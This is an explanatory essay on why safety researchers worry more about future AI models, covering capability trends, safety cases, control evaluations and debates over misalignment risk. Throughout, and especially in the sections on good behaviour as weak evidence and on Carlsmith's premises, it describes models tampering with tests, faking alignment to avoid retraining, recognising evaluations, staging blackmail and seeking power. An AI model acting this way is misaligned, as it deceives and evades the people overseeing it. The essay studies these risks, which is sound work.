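# Why AI safety researchers fear future models more than current ones

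## What the argument claims

AI safety researchers study how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, whether people abuse it, deploy it carelessly or lose control of it. Many of them say they worry less about the models now sold to the public than about the ones that will replace them. They argue that society can tolerate the risks of current models, but that the risks of later models may be much more serious and those models could arrive soon.

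In the online companion to their book on smarter-than-human AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer the question *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?* with "No. The worry is about forthcoming advances in AI." They regard chatbots as a stage on the way to the smarter-than-human machines that leading AI companies say they want to build.

Researchers who fear future models more than current ones may still think current models are dangerous. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), writes that models are already becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. He is more worried about the next few years, when he expects jumps in capability at least as big as the recent ones.

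### How companies make these systems

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. It starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values. In pretraining, the first stage of training, engineers have the network predict the next fragment of each passage in an enormous quantity of text. After each batch, an algorithm adjusts the values to make the predictions slightly better. Training compute is the amount of calculation all this takes.

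The next stage is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The model attempts problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the algorithm makes the rewarded kind of output more likely. Pachocki recalls that in mid-2023, OpenAI's researchers saw the first results that convinced them they could scale this up to produce "reasoning models", which write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. The model's parameters stay fixed after training ends. It can take notes during a job, but it does not keep learning from its work as a new employee would.

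Nobody writes a model's behaviour line by line. Pachocki describes AI as "grown more than designed" and calls OpenAI's large training runs experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Much of the worry about future models arises because engineers can predict fairly well that a larger training run will produce a more capable model, but can predict the model's other traits much less well.

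An AI agent is a model that engineers have connected to tools such as a browser or a command line. After a person sets a goal, the model produces a command, software runs it and returns the result, and this cycle repeats until the job is done. An agent's bad command therefore runs without anyone having to act on it, unlike a chatbot's bad advice, which has no effect until somebody follows it.

Harm can come from misuse, when a person directs a model at a harmful end such as breaking into a hospital's computers, or from misalignment, when a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons why misalignment can arise even when developers mean well. First, the reward used in training usually captures only part of the intended goal, so a model rewarded for code that passes its tests may learn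 to tamper with the tests. Second, the training data never covers every situation, so a model may behave well in familiar situations and badly in a new one. Pachocki expects the distinction between misuse and misalignment to blur, because an agent trained to do harm may go well beyond what its operator wanted.

### The four premises

The case for fearing future models more than current ones, and for acting on that fear now, rests on four premises:

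1. Capabilities will keep rising fast.
2. Danger rises with capability.
3. Safeguards will not keep pace.
4. Preparation takes time, so it must start early.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Without the first, next year's model would be much like this year's, which is tolerable on the argument's own terms. Without the second, a more capable model would be more useful but no more dangerous. Without the third, AI would resemble air travel, which became safer over decades even as airliners grew larger and faster, because engineering and regulation improved more quickly than the hazards grew. Without the fourth, preparation would be quick, and governments and companies could wait until a dangerous model appeared before dealing with it.

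People who share the conclusion hold stronger or weaker versions of the first premise. Some rely on trends, such as the growing length of the tasks that models can finish. Soares and Yudkowsky instead say that nobody knows whether smarter-than-human AI is a decade away or much closer, and that the evidence of danger justifies an international response either way.

Bengio and colleagues support the third premise by arguing that companies can make models more capable by spending more on computing power, but can't solve the open problems of safety that way. The paper puts safety's share of AI publications at an estimated 1 to 3%. That figure is now old, but Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reports for NPR that researchers still see the leading companies as too intent on racing while safety falls behind. The fourth premise also draws on this competition.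 According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race that they cannot safely slow on their own. Slowing it would therefore take laws or agreements between rivals, which take years to put in place.

The argument needs all four premises to hold, which is less likely than any one of them holding. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated the four as independent, would put the chance that all four hold at about 41% (0.8 to the fourth power). But the premises are not really independent, because if AI begins to speed up AI research, capabilities rise faster, safeguards have more to catch up with, and there is less time to prepare. Bengio and colleagues hold that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too soon, and on that view a chance well below 41% would be enough to justify precautions.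 A critic therefore has to show either that some premise is very unlikely or that the precautions would do more harm than their advocates admit.

### A recent statement of the case

In 2026 an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field set out the argument in a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. The statement is a useful example because it grants much of the sceptics' case. The researcher writes that critics have a point about current models, which need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent. If intelligence means how efficiently experience turns into competence, the researcher says, these models lag very far behind people. They also learn only superficially after training, and their high scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to compare models, may partly reflect how hard it is to simulate the novel and hostile situations of the real world.

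The researcher denies that these weaknesses limit the risk from continued progress. A system can learn inefficiently and still become formidable. Chess programs have trained on far more games than a person could play in a lifetime, and they beat every grandmaster. This reply is sound but limited, because chess has fixed rules. The researcher concedes that benchmarks are bad at measuring whether a model that barely learns on the job could cope with people who resist it and a world that keeps changing.

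The researcher argues the first premise cautiously. AI has dramatically accelerated coding, the researcher says, but people still have to interpret ambiguous experiments, decide what to scale up and wait for large runs to finish, and there is no clear trend to extrapolate for those bottlenecks. The researcher instead expects rapid progress because AI research looks like a fairly simple game, in which researchers try to improve a few measurable scores and better scores have usually meant more powerful models. Current models offer new ways to improve those scores, such as trying a wide variety of ideas at small scale and doing advanced mathematics on optimisation problems.

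The second premise rests on two claims. The first is that models, and groups of models, develop unintended goals in training and often do extreme things to achieve them. The second is that the ability to overpower humanity would give them many new and undesirable ways to achieve those goals. The researcher concludes that nobody should be confident that a powerful model will stay within bounds once people can no longer constrain it.

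That conclusion follows from the two lines, but they do not establish the researcher's stronger claim that such models would probably destroy humanity. The stronger claim also relies on what the researcher admits is a guess, that systems built to run huge engineering projects would industrialise the planet until people could not live on it.

Researchers often test a model by staging a situation in which it seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved. The researcher expects future models to recognise these tests and behave well in them, so good results will be almost no evidence of how the models would act if the chance were real. On this view, today's models may be the last whose good behaviour in a test is informative. The researcher also argues that slowing AI development would not be enough by itself, and that advice from better models on solving the problem might be subtly biased.

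Behaviour can hardly refute the claim if misbehaviour counts as evidence of bad goals and good behaviour counts for little. The worry may still be correct, but settling it would take other evidence. Pachocki sees promise in monitors with direct access to a network's internal activity. He also reports that OpenAI's main current method, reading the model's written chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. If monitoring internal activity worked well, the researcher's case would be much weaker.

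### An old claim with new speakers

Warnings about the next AI model predate ChatGPT, and some of the early ones were wrong. In 2019 OpenAI held a dinner in San Francisco to discuss the implications of GPT-2, a language model it had just built. The security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended as Google's representative to argue that OpenAI's caution was unreasonable, and looking back he thinks that position was basically right. Each generation of models turns out to be tolerable, and concern moves to the next. This pattern would look the same whether the danger was approaching or imaginary, so only evidence about the argument's premises can show which it is.

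In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural network research, signed it, as did philosophers including David Chalmers and Peter Singer. Later that year Bengio, Hinton and their co-authors circulated the first version of the paper that Science published in May 2024.

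All four premises are in that paper. Bengio and colleagues granted that the systems of the time lacked important capabilities and had little autonomy. But they noted that each year investment in training the leading models was tripling, chips were becoming 1.4 times as cost-effective, and training algorithms were becoming 2.5 times as efficient. Together, these rates imply a roughly tenfold annual increase in effective training compute. They thought AI might outperform people across many critical domains within that decade or the next, and they asked companies and public funders to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use.

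The paper described autonomy as a work in progress, and it has since arrived. Pachocki writes that reasoning models now operate computers, collaborate with one another and carry out research projects. The worst outcomes in the paper, which range from large-scale loss of life to human extinction, have not occurred.

Many of the warnings now come from inside the companies. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. The signatories, including Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, see a real risk that capabilities will outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. In *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs*, Maggie Harrison Dupré (2026) reported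 that OpenAI said in August it was slowing the development and release of new models over security and alignment concerns. By November, Pachocki was proposing industry-wide limits and suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, as the shared metric, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) attributes the new urgency to a wave of incidents in which AI agents misbehaved and to an apparent acceleration in AI progress. Cotra shares much of the concern but calls the science of losing control "nascent". There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control.

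### Which models are in the future

"Future model" can mean a system that nobody has trained yet, or one that a company already uses but has not released to the public. For example, at the start of August 2026, Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had produced ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science with "an internal version of Astra, our next major model".

This internal use is heavy. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August, OpenAI's median researcher was spending more than $600 a day on computing for AI agents, and researchers at the 90th percentile were spending more than $7,000.

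The general public cannot misuse an unreleased model, but someone could steal it, and if it is misaligned, it could do damage well before any launch. It could reach the company's own systems first, and safeguards there may also be weaker. In *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026), the researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning say that companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they run internally. Bengio and colleagues had already objected to rules that rely on tests companies run shortly before launch, and wanted outside auditors to have access from the start of development.

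The gap between internal and public models also makes the evidence harder to assess. Pachocki's expectation that progress could continue into AI improving itself, like some of the fears that company staff voice, rests on internal results that outsiders cannot check. A sceptic who judges by the public models may be looking at an earlier generation than the employee they disagree with.

### The main objections

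Some critics think present AI is overhyped and that talk of doom flatters the industry as much as talk of utopia does. In *Behind the Curtain* (2024), Axios editor Scott Rosenberg called the shared belief in AI's enormous power self-serving, and observed that new technologies tend to have big effects, but smaller ones than their promoters promised. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* (2026), technology journalist Casey Newton agrees that the companies make "lousy messengers" on safety but thinks ignoring them would be foolish.

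Others accept that progress has been fast but expect it to slow as money, data or easy improvements run short. Still others expect capabilities to grow but their effects to come slowly, because firms and institutions take years to reorganise around a new technology. That would leave more time to prepare than the fourth premise allows. Many AI researchers also believe that better models will help to solve alignment, which counts against the third premise.

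A last objection is that attention to hypothetical systems may come at the expense of people harmed today by misinformation and algorithmic discrimination. Bengio and colleagues answer that present and future harms often share mechanisms and remedies, so work on one helps with the other. This is true of company liability and outside audits, but less clearly true of research on whether a model would resist human control.

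## Theory: why danger may rise with capability

Machines can become more capable without becoming more dangerous, as pocket calculators did when they became far faster over the decades. The second premise, that danger rises with capability, therefore needs reasons specific to AI. Some of the reasons theorists give concern misuse, and others concern misalignment.

### Misuse and thresholds

Many serious crimes take a long series of steps, and a person who fails at any one of them fails entirely. Someone trying to make a biological weapon has to obtain a dangerous organism, grow it, keep it alive and spread it. A model whose help falls just short of a working weapon does little damage, so a small improvement that lets it supply the missing step may greatly increase the damage it does.

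Suppose a plot has ten steps and the plotter gets one try at each. If every step has a 70% chance of success, the whole plot succeeds about 3% of the time (0.7 to the tenth power). At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. A rise from 70% to 90% would look like ordinary progress on a benchmark that scored the steps separately, but it would make the whole plot about twelve times as likely to work.

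Real plots are less tidy, because a patient attacker can repeat a failed step, which improves the early chances and makes the later rise less steep. Attackers also differ in skill. A trained virologist needs less help than a student, so they cross their thresholds at different times, and the total risk rises gradually instead of jumping. Some steps also need materials, equipment and hands-on skill that no chatbot can supply. If one step keeps a 5% chance of success, perfect help with the other nine can't raise the total above 5%. So there is good reason to expect the risk of misuse to grow unevenly, with long periods of little change, but we can't tell from theory alone which model will end such a period.

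### How inability arguments work and why they expire

Developers need a way to show that a model is still below such a threshold. One option is a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Safety cases are common in nuclear power and aviation, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett et al., 2024) describes what one might look like for a frontier model. The developer has to start from the assumption that the system is unsafe and argue otherwise.

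The sketch has four parts. The scope specifies the model, who can use it and which safeguards surround it. The objective sets an acceptable level of risk, for example a yearly chance below one in ten million that the model causes an event that kills a thousand or more people. The argument breaks that objective into smaller claims, and the evidence supports each claim with test results, expert consultations and reports from outsiders who tried to make the model do harm.

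The sketch relies on an inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. Experts first draw up "red lines", capabilities that a model would need to cause a catastrophe. The developer then tests whether the model falls short of them. Because users keep finding better prompts and tools after a release, Buhl and colleagues add a buffer to allow for a year of such improvements and a certain amount of further training. Once a model exceeds the buffer, the developer must write a new safety case.

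An inability argument is attractive because it doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. A model that can't plan a cyberattack won't carry one out, whether the bad intentions come from its user or arise in its training. But because the argument relies only on inability, it fails as soon as the model can do the harmful thing.

Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* describes how quickly evidence for a model's safety can become outdated. Researchers released Lab-Bench, a test of practical biology knowledge, in July 2024. By September, OpenAI's o1-preview scored 75% at correcting errors in laboratory instructions, against about 79% for human experts with internet access. A high score removes one of the developer's reasons for saying that a model couldn't help to build a weapon, though it does not show that the model could.

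Lawrence Chan of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told Transformer that the claim then becomes that a model can't do dangerous things while people watch it closely. To test that claim, researchers run control evaluations. They assume the model is trying to defeat its safeguards, devise strategies it could use, and see whether any work. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, which develops these tests, compares this to a bank that expects some tellers to be dishonest and designs its procedures accordingly.

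A developer can also argue that a capable model would not use its dangerous abilities, but Buhl and colleagues conceded in 2024 that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities. This problem already arises in computer security. If Pachocki is right that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into systems, a developer can no longer claim that its models lack that ability.

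### Why good behaviour may be weak evidence

People trust surgeons and pilots with dangerous abilities largely because of their records. A model's good record may be weaker evidence of safety. A misaligned model that understood its situation well enough could predict that its developers would retrain it if they noticed its aim. It would then have a reason to behave well until misbehaviour had a fair chance of success. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called the eventual change in behaviour a "treacherous turn" in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

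Suppose such a model would gain *G* by misbehaving successfully and lose *C* by failing, and that its chance of success is *p*. Misbehaviour benefits the model on average only if *p* is greater than *C* / (*G* + *C*). When the gain and the loss are equal, this threshold is one half. A weak model would almost always fail, so it does better to cooperate. Once greater capability raises *p* above the threshold, a model with the same aim does better to misbehave.

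A good record can still be reassuring if a misaligned model would be bad at keeping one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden aim, and the model passes a test that every well-aligned model passes. If a model with a hidden aim would hide it so poorly that it passed only 10% of the time, the developer's estimate should fall to about 2%. If a more capable model would hide its aim well enough to pass 95% of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 19%. Passing the test is therefore much weaker evidence that the more capable model is well aligned.

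The reasoning applies only to models that have an aim that outlasts a single task, some grasp of how developers respond to misbehaviour, and skill at concealment. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, believes that current models mostly do not meet these conditions. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Hubinger calls most of them "pretty well aligned" and explains why later ones might not be.

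In early 2024, Hubinger estimated the odds that each of three routes to misalignment would be catastrophic. In the first, pretraining alone produces a model with its own harmful goals. Hubinger put the odds for this route at 5 to 10%, but has since lowered them to 1 to 5% because pretraining has kept producing predictors without goals of their own, even at much larger scale.

The second route, at 10 to 15%, involves the characters that a model learns to imitate. Text contains many kinds of character, and reinforcement learning strengthens whichever ones earn reward. A weak model that imitates a brilliant schemer does it badly and scores poorly, so training favours cruder characters. The misaligned characters researchers have found so far tend to be crude. For instance, they resort to blackmail in staged tests or write out their bad intentions in their reasoning. A more capable network could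 imitate the schemer well enough to earn reward, and developers would find this harder to notice.

Hubinger worries most about long-horizon reinforcement learning, and gave that route a probability of 20 to 25%. A company that wanted an AI chief executive might train models to run businesses over long periods. Money, influence and staying in operation all help with that task, so the training would reward a model for seeking them. Enough of this training could produce a model with consistent long-term goals, which would have reason to fake good behaviour to keep those goals. Rewarding results would no longer correct the goals, because the model would already be earning the rewards while faking. In November 2025 Hubinger thought developers had not yet done much training of this kind but were clearly moving towards it.

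Optimists reply that trained habits generalise. One commenter on *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* argues that models reason like the people whose writing they learned from, rather than deriving their behaviour from an abstract goal. On this view, a model that has learned to accept correction will probably keep accepting it. Each well-aligned model can also help supervise its successor, which is only slightly smarter, and developers can learn from failures as bridge builders do. The commenter adds that researchers can look inside the network for signs of deception, so they don't have to rely on its behaviour alone.

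Hubinger agrees that this broadly describes current models, calls it the main hope for future ones, and puts the chance of catastrophe below 50% for every route. But if a training task can be completed only by gathering resources and power, a model must gather them to earn high reward, even if it started out benign. Hubinger also denies that developers could always learn from a failure, because a misaligned model that helped design its successor could pass on its own aims without having to overpower anyone.

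Much then depends on how far apart successive models are. Hubinger holds that capability grows exponentially, so the gap widens and supervision gets harder. Another commenter, who worked on the Epoch Capabilities Index, replies that whether growth is exponential depends on the unit. The index combines many benchmarks into one score, which has risen roughly linearly. The length of tasks models can finish has grown exponentially, but its logarithm has also risen linearly. Neither scale was built to measure how well one model can supervise the next. Researchers could measure that directly by having an older model look for faults planted in a newer one.

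The optimists have been right more often so far, because trained habits do carry over to most new situations. The worry is about a real opportunity to escape correction, which training can hardly include. A model's good conduct elsewhere may be a poor guide to how it would act then.

### Judging work beyond one's own ability

Reinforcement learning requires a judge of the model's work, and that judge can be wrong. If a reviewer misses a subtle flaw in a program, training rewards the model for flawed code. This matters little with a weak model, because people can read its work, find the mistake and correct the training. Hubinger worries that people will lose this ability once a model's work is too complex to follow. Training would then favour work that looks good to the judges, and nobody would have a reliable way to tell when it was bad.

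In late 2025 Hubinger did not think developers had reached that point. Records of a model's actions could be so long that people found another model's help useful in reading them, but a person could still understand each part. Jan Leike, another alignment researcher, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that the field is still working "on easy mode", because models are not yet really superhuman.

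People already depend on many things they do not understand. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano says that a world in which only AI systems understood certain things would not be inherently bad. Most people could not explain how a parcel reaches their door, but they rely on competition, complaints, courts and the fact that other people understand the delivery business. If no human understood the work, people could not rely on that human expertise.

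Checking is also often easier than doing. Someone who plays chess badly can still see who has won, and a computer can check every line of a proof that no person could have found. Judging an AI's work is hardest where no quick check exists, as with advice on economic policy or a plan for a ten-year research programme. Safety research has many questions of this kind, which is some reason to expect AI to help less with safety than with mathematics.

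### Carlsmith's chain of premises

These mechanisms do not by themselves add up to a catastrophe. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, links them in six steps, all of which would have to happen by 2070:

1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy. The systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what they could gain from power over people.
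2. Companies or governments have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It is much harder to build ones that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway.
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways and cause great harm, such as more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. The power-seeking grows until it has permanently disempowered nearly all of humanity.
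6. This amounts to an existential catastrophe, meaning the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave each step a rough probability, assuming the earlier steps had happened. Such probabilities can be multiplied even though the steps are related, and their product was about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

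Modest changes of opinion about each step can double an estimate of this kind. Six steps at 61% each multiply to about 5%, and six at 68% multiply to about 10%. Carlsmith called the 5% figure subjective and "highly-unstable", and it is more useful for finding where people disagree than as a measurement.

Rising capability bears most directly on step 1. It also supports step 2, since useful systems attract money, and to some extent step 5, since stronger systems are harder to stop. Step 5 also depends on how well people defend themselves, perhaps with AI of their own. Step 3 concerns the difficulty of alignment, and rising benchmark scores are evidence about that only when combined with the arguments about concealment and judging. Step 4 depends on what developers deploy and how it behaves, and step 6 is largely a moral judgement. If the probability of step 1 rose from 61% to 100% and the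 others stayed the same, the total would rise only from 5% to about 8%. A person can therefore accept every claim about fast progress and still think that catastrophe is unlikely.

Carlsmith also calls the popular comparison with chimpanzees, whose fate depends on a more intelligent species, "suggestive, but far from airtight". Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but do not control what happens to them, and chimpanzees did not shape human evolution, whereas people can shape many aspects of how they build AI. Carlsmith relies more on the difference between passive and active hazards. Nuclear contamination is hard to clean up but does not resist the cleanup, whereas a capable AI system seeking power would work against the people trying to contain it, and more capability would make it better at doing so.

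### How early preparation has to start

If danger rises with capability, the faster capability grows, the more harmless a system will look when work on safeguards has to begin. Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and a safeguard takes *L* months to build. Work must start *L* months before capability reaches the danger level, when it is still lower than that level by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*).

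If a safeguard takes 18 months to develop and capability doubles every 3.6 months, capability will double five times during that time, so work must start when capability is at 1/32 of the danger level. If capability doubles every seven months, work must start at about one-sixth of that level. Both rates are close to ones that METR has measured for the length of tasks models can finish. If models became dangerous once they could do jobs that take a skilled person 320 hours, work on the safeguard would have to start when they could do 10-hour jobs at the faster rate, or 54-hour jobs at the slower one.

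The factor depends only on the ratio of *L* to *d*. A safeguard that took nine months at the faster rate would have to begin at a factor of 5.7, almost the same as for one that took 18 months at the slower rate. Faster safety work can therefore substitute for slower AI progress.

The factor of 32 also depends on the unit. An index that rises in a straight line would have no such factor, although the starting date would still be 18 months ahead of the danger. The formula also treats the danger level as known, but nobody knows it. An error of a factor of four in that level is two doublings, or about seven months at the faster rate and 14 at the slower.

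AI can pass through the range of human ability quickly. MIRI, Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute, points out that in the board game Go, AI went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best in about a year. A safeguard that took 18 months to develop, begun on the day of the first victory, would have been ready six months too late. Go lends itself to fast progress, though, because a program can play itself millions of times and every game has a clear winner. The first commenter on Hubinger's post expects AI to take 5 to 20 years to cross the range of human intelligence in general, and sees this as evidence against older predictions that it would happen almost at once.

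In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, a problem too remote to work on. How remote the danger is depends on the growth rate. If AI became dangerous at a thousand times today's capability, ten doublings would bring it to that level, which would take three years at the faster rate. Work on a safeguard that takes 18 months to build would then have to begin within 18 months. At the slower rate, it could wait more than four years. Ng's comparison holds up if growth stalls, or if AI's current path does not lead to the danger at all.

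It also suggests a better objection, that people can't usefully prepare for something when they don't know what form it will take. Planning sewers for Mars would be wasted effort before anyone knew how settlers would live. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, defends early action by pointing to climate change, antibiotic resistance, government debt and unaffordable housing, which would all be easier to deal with now if people had acted decades ago. These examples were chosen with hindsight, and they leave out preparations for problems that never came. The group accepts that preparing is less useful when a risk is harder to foresee.

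Some preparation needs little foresight. Hubinger recommends building "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately make misaligned so that they can practise detecting and correcting the fault. Because the researchers know what fault they introduced, they can tell which methods work. It is uncertain whether those methods would still work on a far more capable model.

### Is capability the same as power?

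The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed theoretical objection to the second premise in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools under human control. They offer this view as a description of present AI, a prediction for the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it.

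Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI capabilities affect the world in stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people decide to use the products, and organisations eventually rearrange their work around them. Each stage can only happen so fast, so they expect the large economic and social effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) they add that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. This gives institutions many opportunities to intervene and makes the speed of development less important.

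Their evidence includes the caution of hospitals, courts and insurers. They found about 50 kinds of decision in which organisations use software to predict what individuals will do, and most still relied on decades-old statistical methods. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in practice. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

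The AI Futures Project replies that the boldest users set the pace of adoption, and that individuals adopt chatbots without waiting for their institutions. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor respond to such figures by asking what people use AI for. In an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors said they used AI, only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before.

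A second part of the objection separates intelligence from power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. They argue that people are powerful more because of their tools and organisations than their brains, and that AI adds to those tools. They expect AI to have only a small advantage in fields where chance limits everyone, and predict that it will not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes the related point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that a president is powerful because millions of people regard the government as legitimate, and that cleverness alone does not give someone that authority.

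Critics accept that power has other sources but doubt that only humans will have them. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why ability should stop at the level of today's best people. In forecasting, selected amateurs outdid the pundits, and organised teams with better tools then outdid the amateurs. A reader of Patel's essay observes that a single AI is already a collective, since it can copy itself and share what it knows, so it may have the cooperation that makes human groups powerful. Copies of a model would still need people to grant them authority, at least at first, but companies grant some whenever they give an agent access to their accounts and computers.

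Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can control AI without solving alignment. They would rely mainly on audits before deployment, monitoring during it and strict limits on what a system may access, as computer security does. They favour similar defences against misuse. The best protection against fraudulent emails, in their view, is a filter at the receiving end, because a model that refused to write anything a fraudster could use would be useless to everyone else. The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human level, but it compares a much more capable adversary to a foreign intelligence service, against which good passwords do not help much. Spy agencies therefore also try to make sure their own staff are loyal, which is the equivalent of alignment.

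The two sides draw opposite conclusions from uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They want governments to reduce the uncertainty and to build resilience, the capacity to absorb many kinds of shock. They warn that drastic restrictions would make matters worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. The AI Futures Project recalls early March 2020, when some people thought a pandemic was too speculative to act on because predicting one required several unproven assumptions. The project is right that uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if the danger were absent, but one well-chosen example does not show how often such alarms prove correct.

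The objection no longer depends on slow technical progress, if it ever did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative. They still think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change, and they treat alignment as one defence among many. The 2025 guide argued that AI able to improve itself would still face limits outside the technology, although a footnote admitted that Narayanan and Kapoor were more likely to be wrong if AI did improve itself. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to them, argues that a gradual start does not show that a technology will follow the usual course.

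Slow institutions are a convincing reason to expect slow change in medicine, law and government. They offer less protection against misuse, because criminals don't need institutional approval to use a model. They also offer little protection inside AI companies, which the AI Futures Project describes as lightly regulated and unusually skilled at putting new models to work. Slow adoption can also be a hazard, because a hospital that takes years to approve a diagnostic tool may take just as long to replace software that attackers have learned to break.

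## Trends in computing power, training methods and benchmark scores

The first premise, that capabilities will keep rising fast, is easier to test than the second, because researchers can measure what goes into a model and how well it scores. Companies improve their models by using more computing power, finding methods that use it more efficiently, and doing much more reinforcement learning than they did before 2024.

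### Training compute

Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. Companies seldom publish the total, but outsiders can estimate it for pretraining as 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable values in the network) and *D* is the number of tokens (the fragments of text it trains on). Alibaba's Qwen2-72B has 72 billion parameters and trained on 7 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

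Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a set of estimates that the research organisation updated in November, puts growth in the training compute of frontier language models at fivefold a year since 2020. That is a rise of about 10,000-fold in total. The uncertainty is modest, with Epoch AI giving a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold a year. Its estimates for this and related quantities are:

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time |
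|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years |
| Length of frontier training runs | 1.4× | 2.1 years |

Most of the growth in compute comes from increased spending. If spending rises 3.5-fold a year and each dollar buys 49% more compute each year, total compute should grow about 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured rate. With a constant budget, better chips would take about four years to produce one year's growth at the current rate.

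### Better methods

Algorithmic efficiency improves when models need less compute to get the same result. Researchers measure it by comparing how much compute older and newer models needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Epoch researchers estimated in 2024 that the compute required halves about every eight months. That is slightly faster than the 2.5-fold yearly improvement Bengio and colleagues used, but the estimate's 95% interval ran from five to 14 months. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate from a combined capability score and got results consistent with earlier work.

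Small models have improved substantially since 2023. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI gives Meta's LLaMA-33B, from early 2023, a score of 107. It gives Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, a model of about the same size from April 2026, a score of 145, which is higher than any model had scored by the end of 2024. Only part of this gain comes from better algorithms, because developers now also train small models on far more text and often on the output of larger models.

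The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning is much less certain. To estimate the total for Kimi K2 Thinking, a 2025 reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot, Epoch AI had to assume that the extra training used anywhere from 1% to 100% as much compute as the original model. For Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, the assumed range for reinforcement learning was 10% to 100% of pretraining compute.

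The share of training compute used for reinforcement learning affects how long fast progress can last. If a company uses 1% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, it can increase the reinforcement learning a hundredfold and only about double its total compute. Once the two are equal, another hundredfold increase would multiply the total by about 50. Part of the recent progress may therefore have come from a one-time expansion that needed relatively little extra compute, but outsiders don't know how much room for it remains.

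### What scaling laws predict

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, that predicts how a model's error will fall as the run gets larger. DeepMind researchers published a widely used one in 2022:

*L* = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

*L* is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token, averaged over a large body of text. *E* is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The second term is the error from having too few parameters, and the third is the error from too little data. The researchers' fitted values were 1.69 for *E*, 406.4 for *A*, 410.7 for *B*, 0.34 for α and 0.28 for β.

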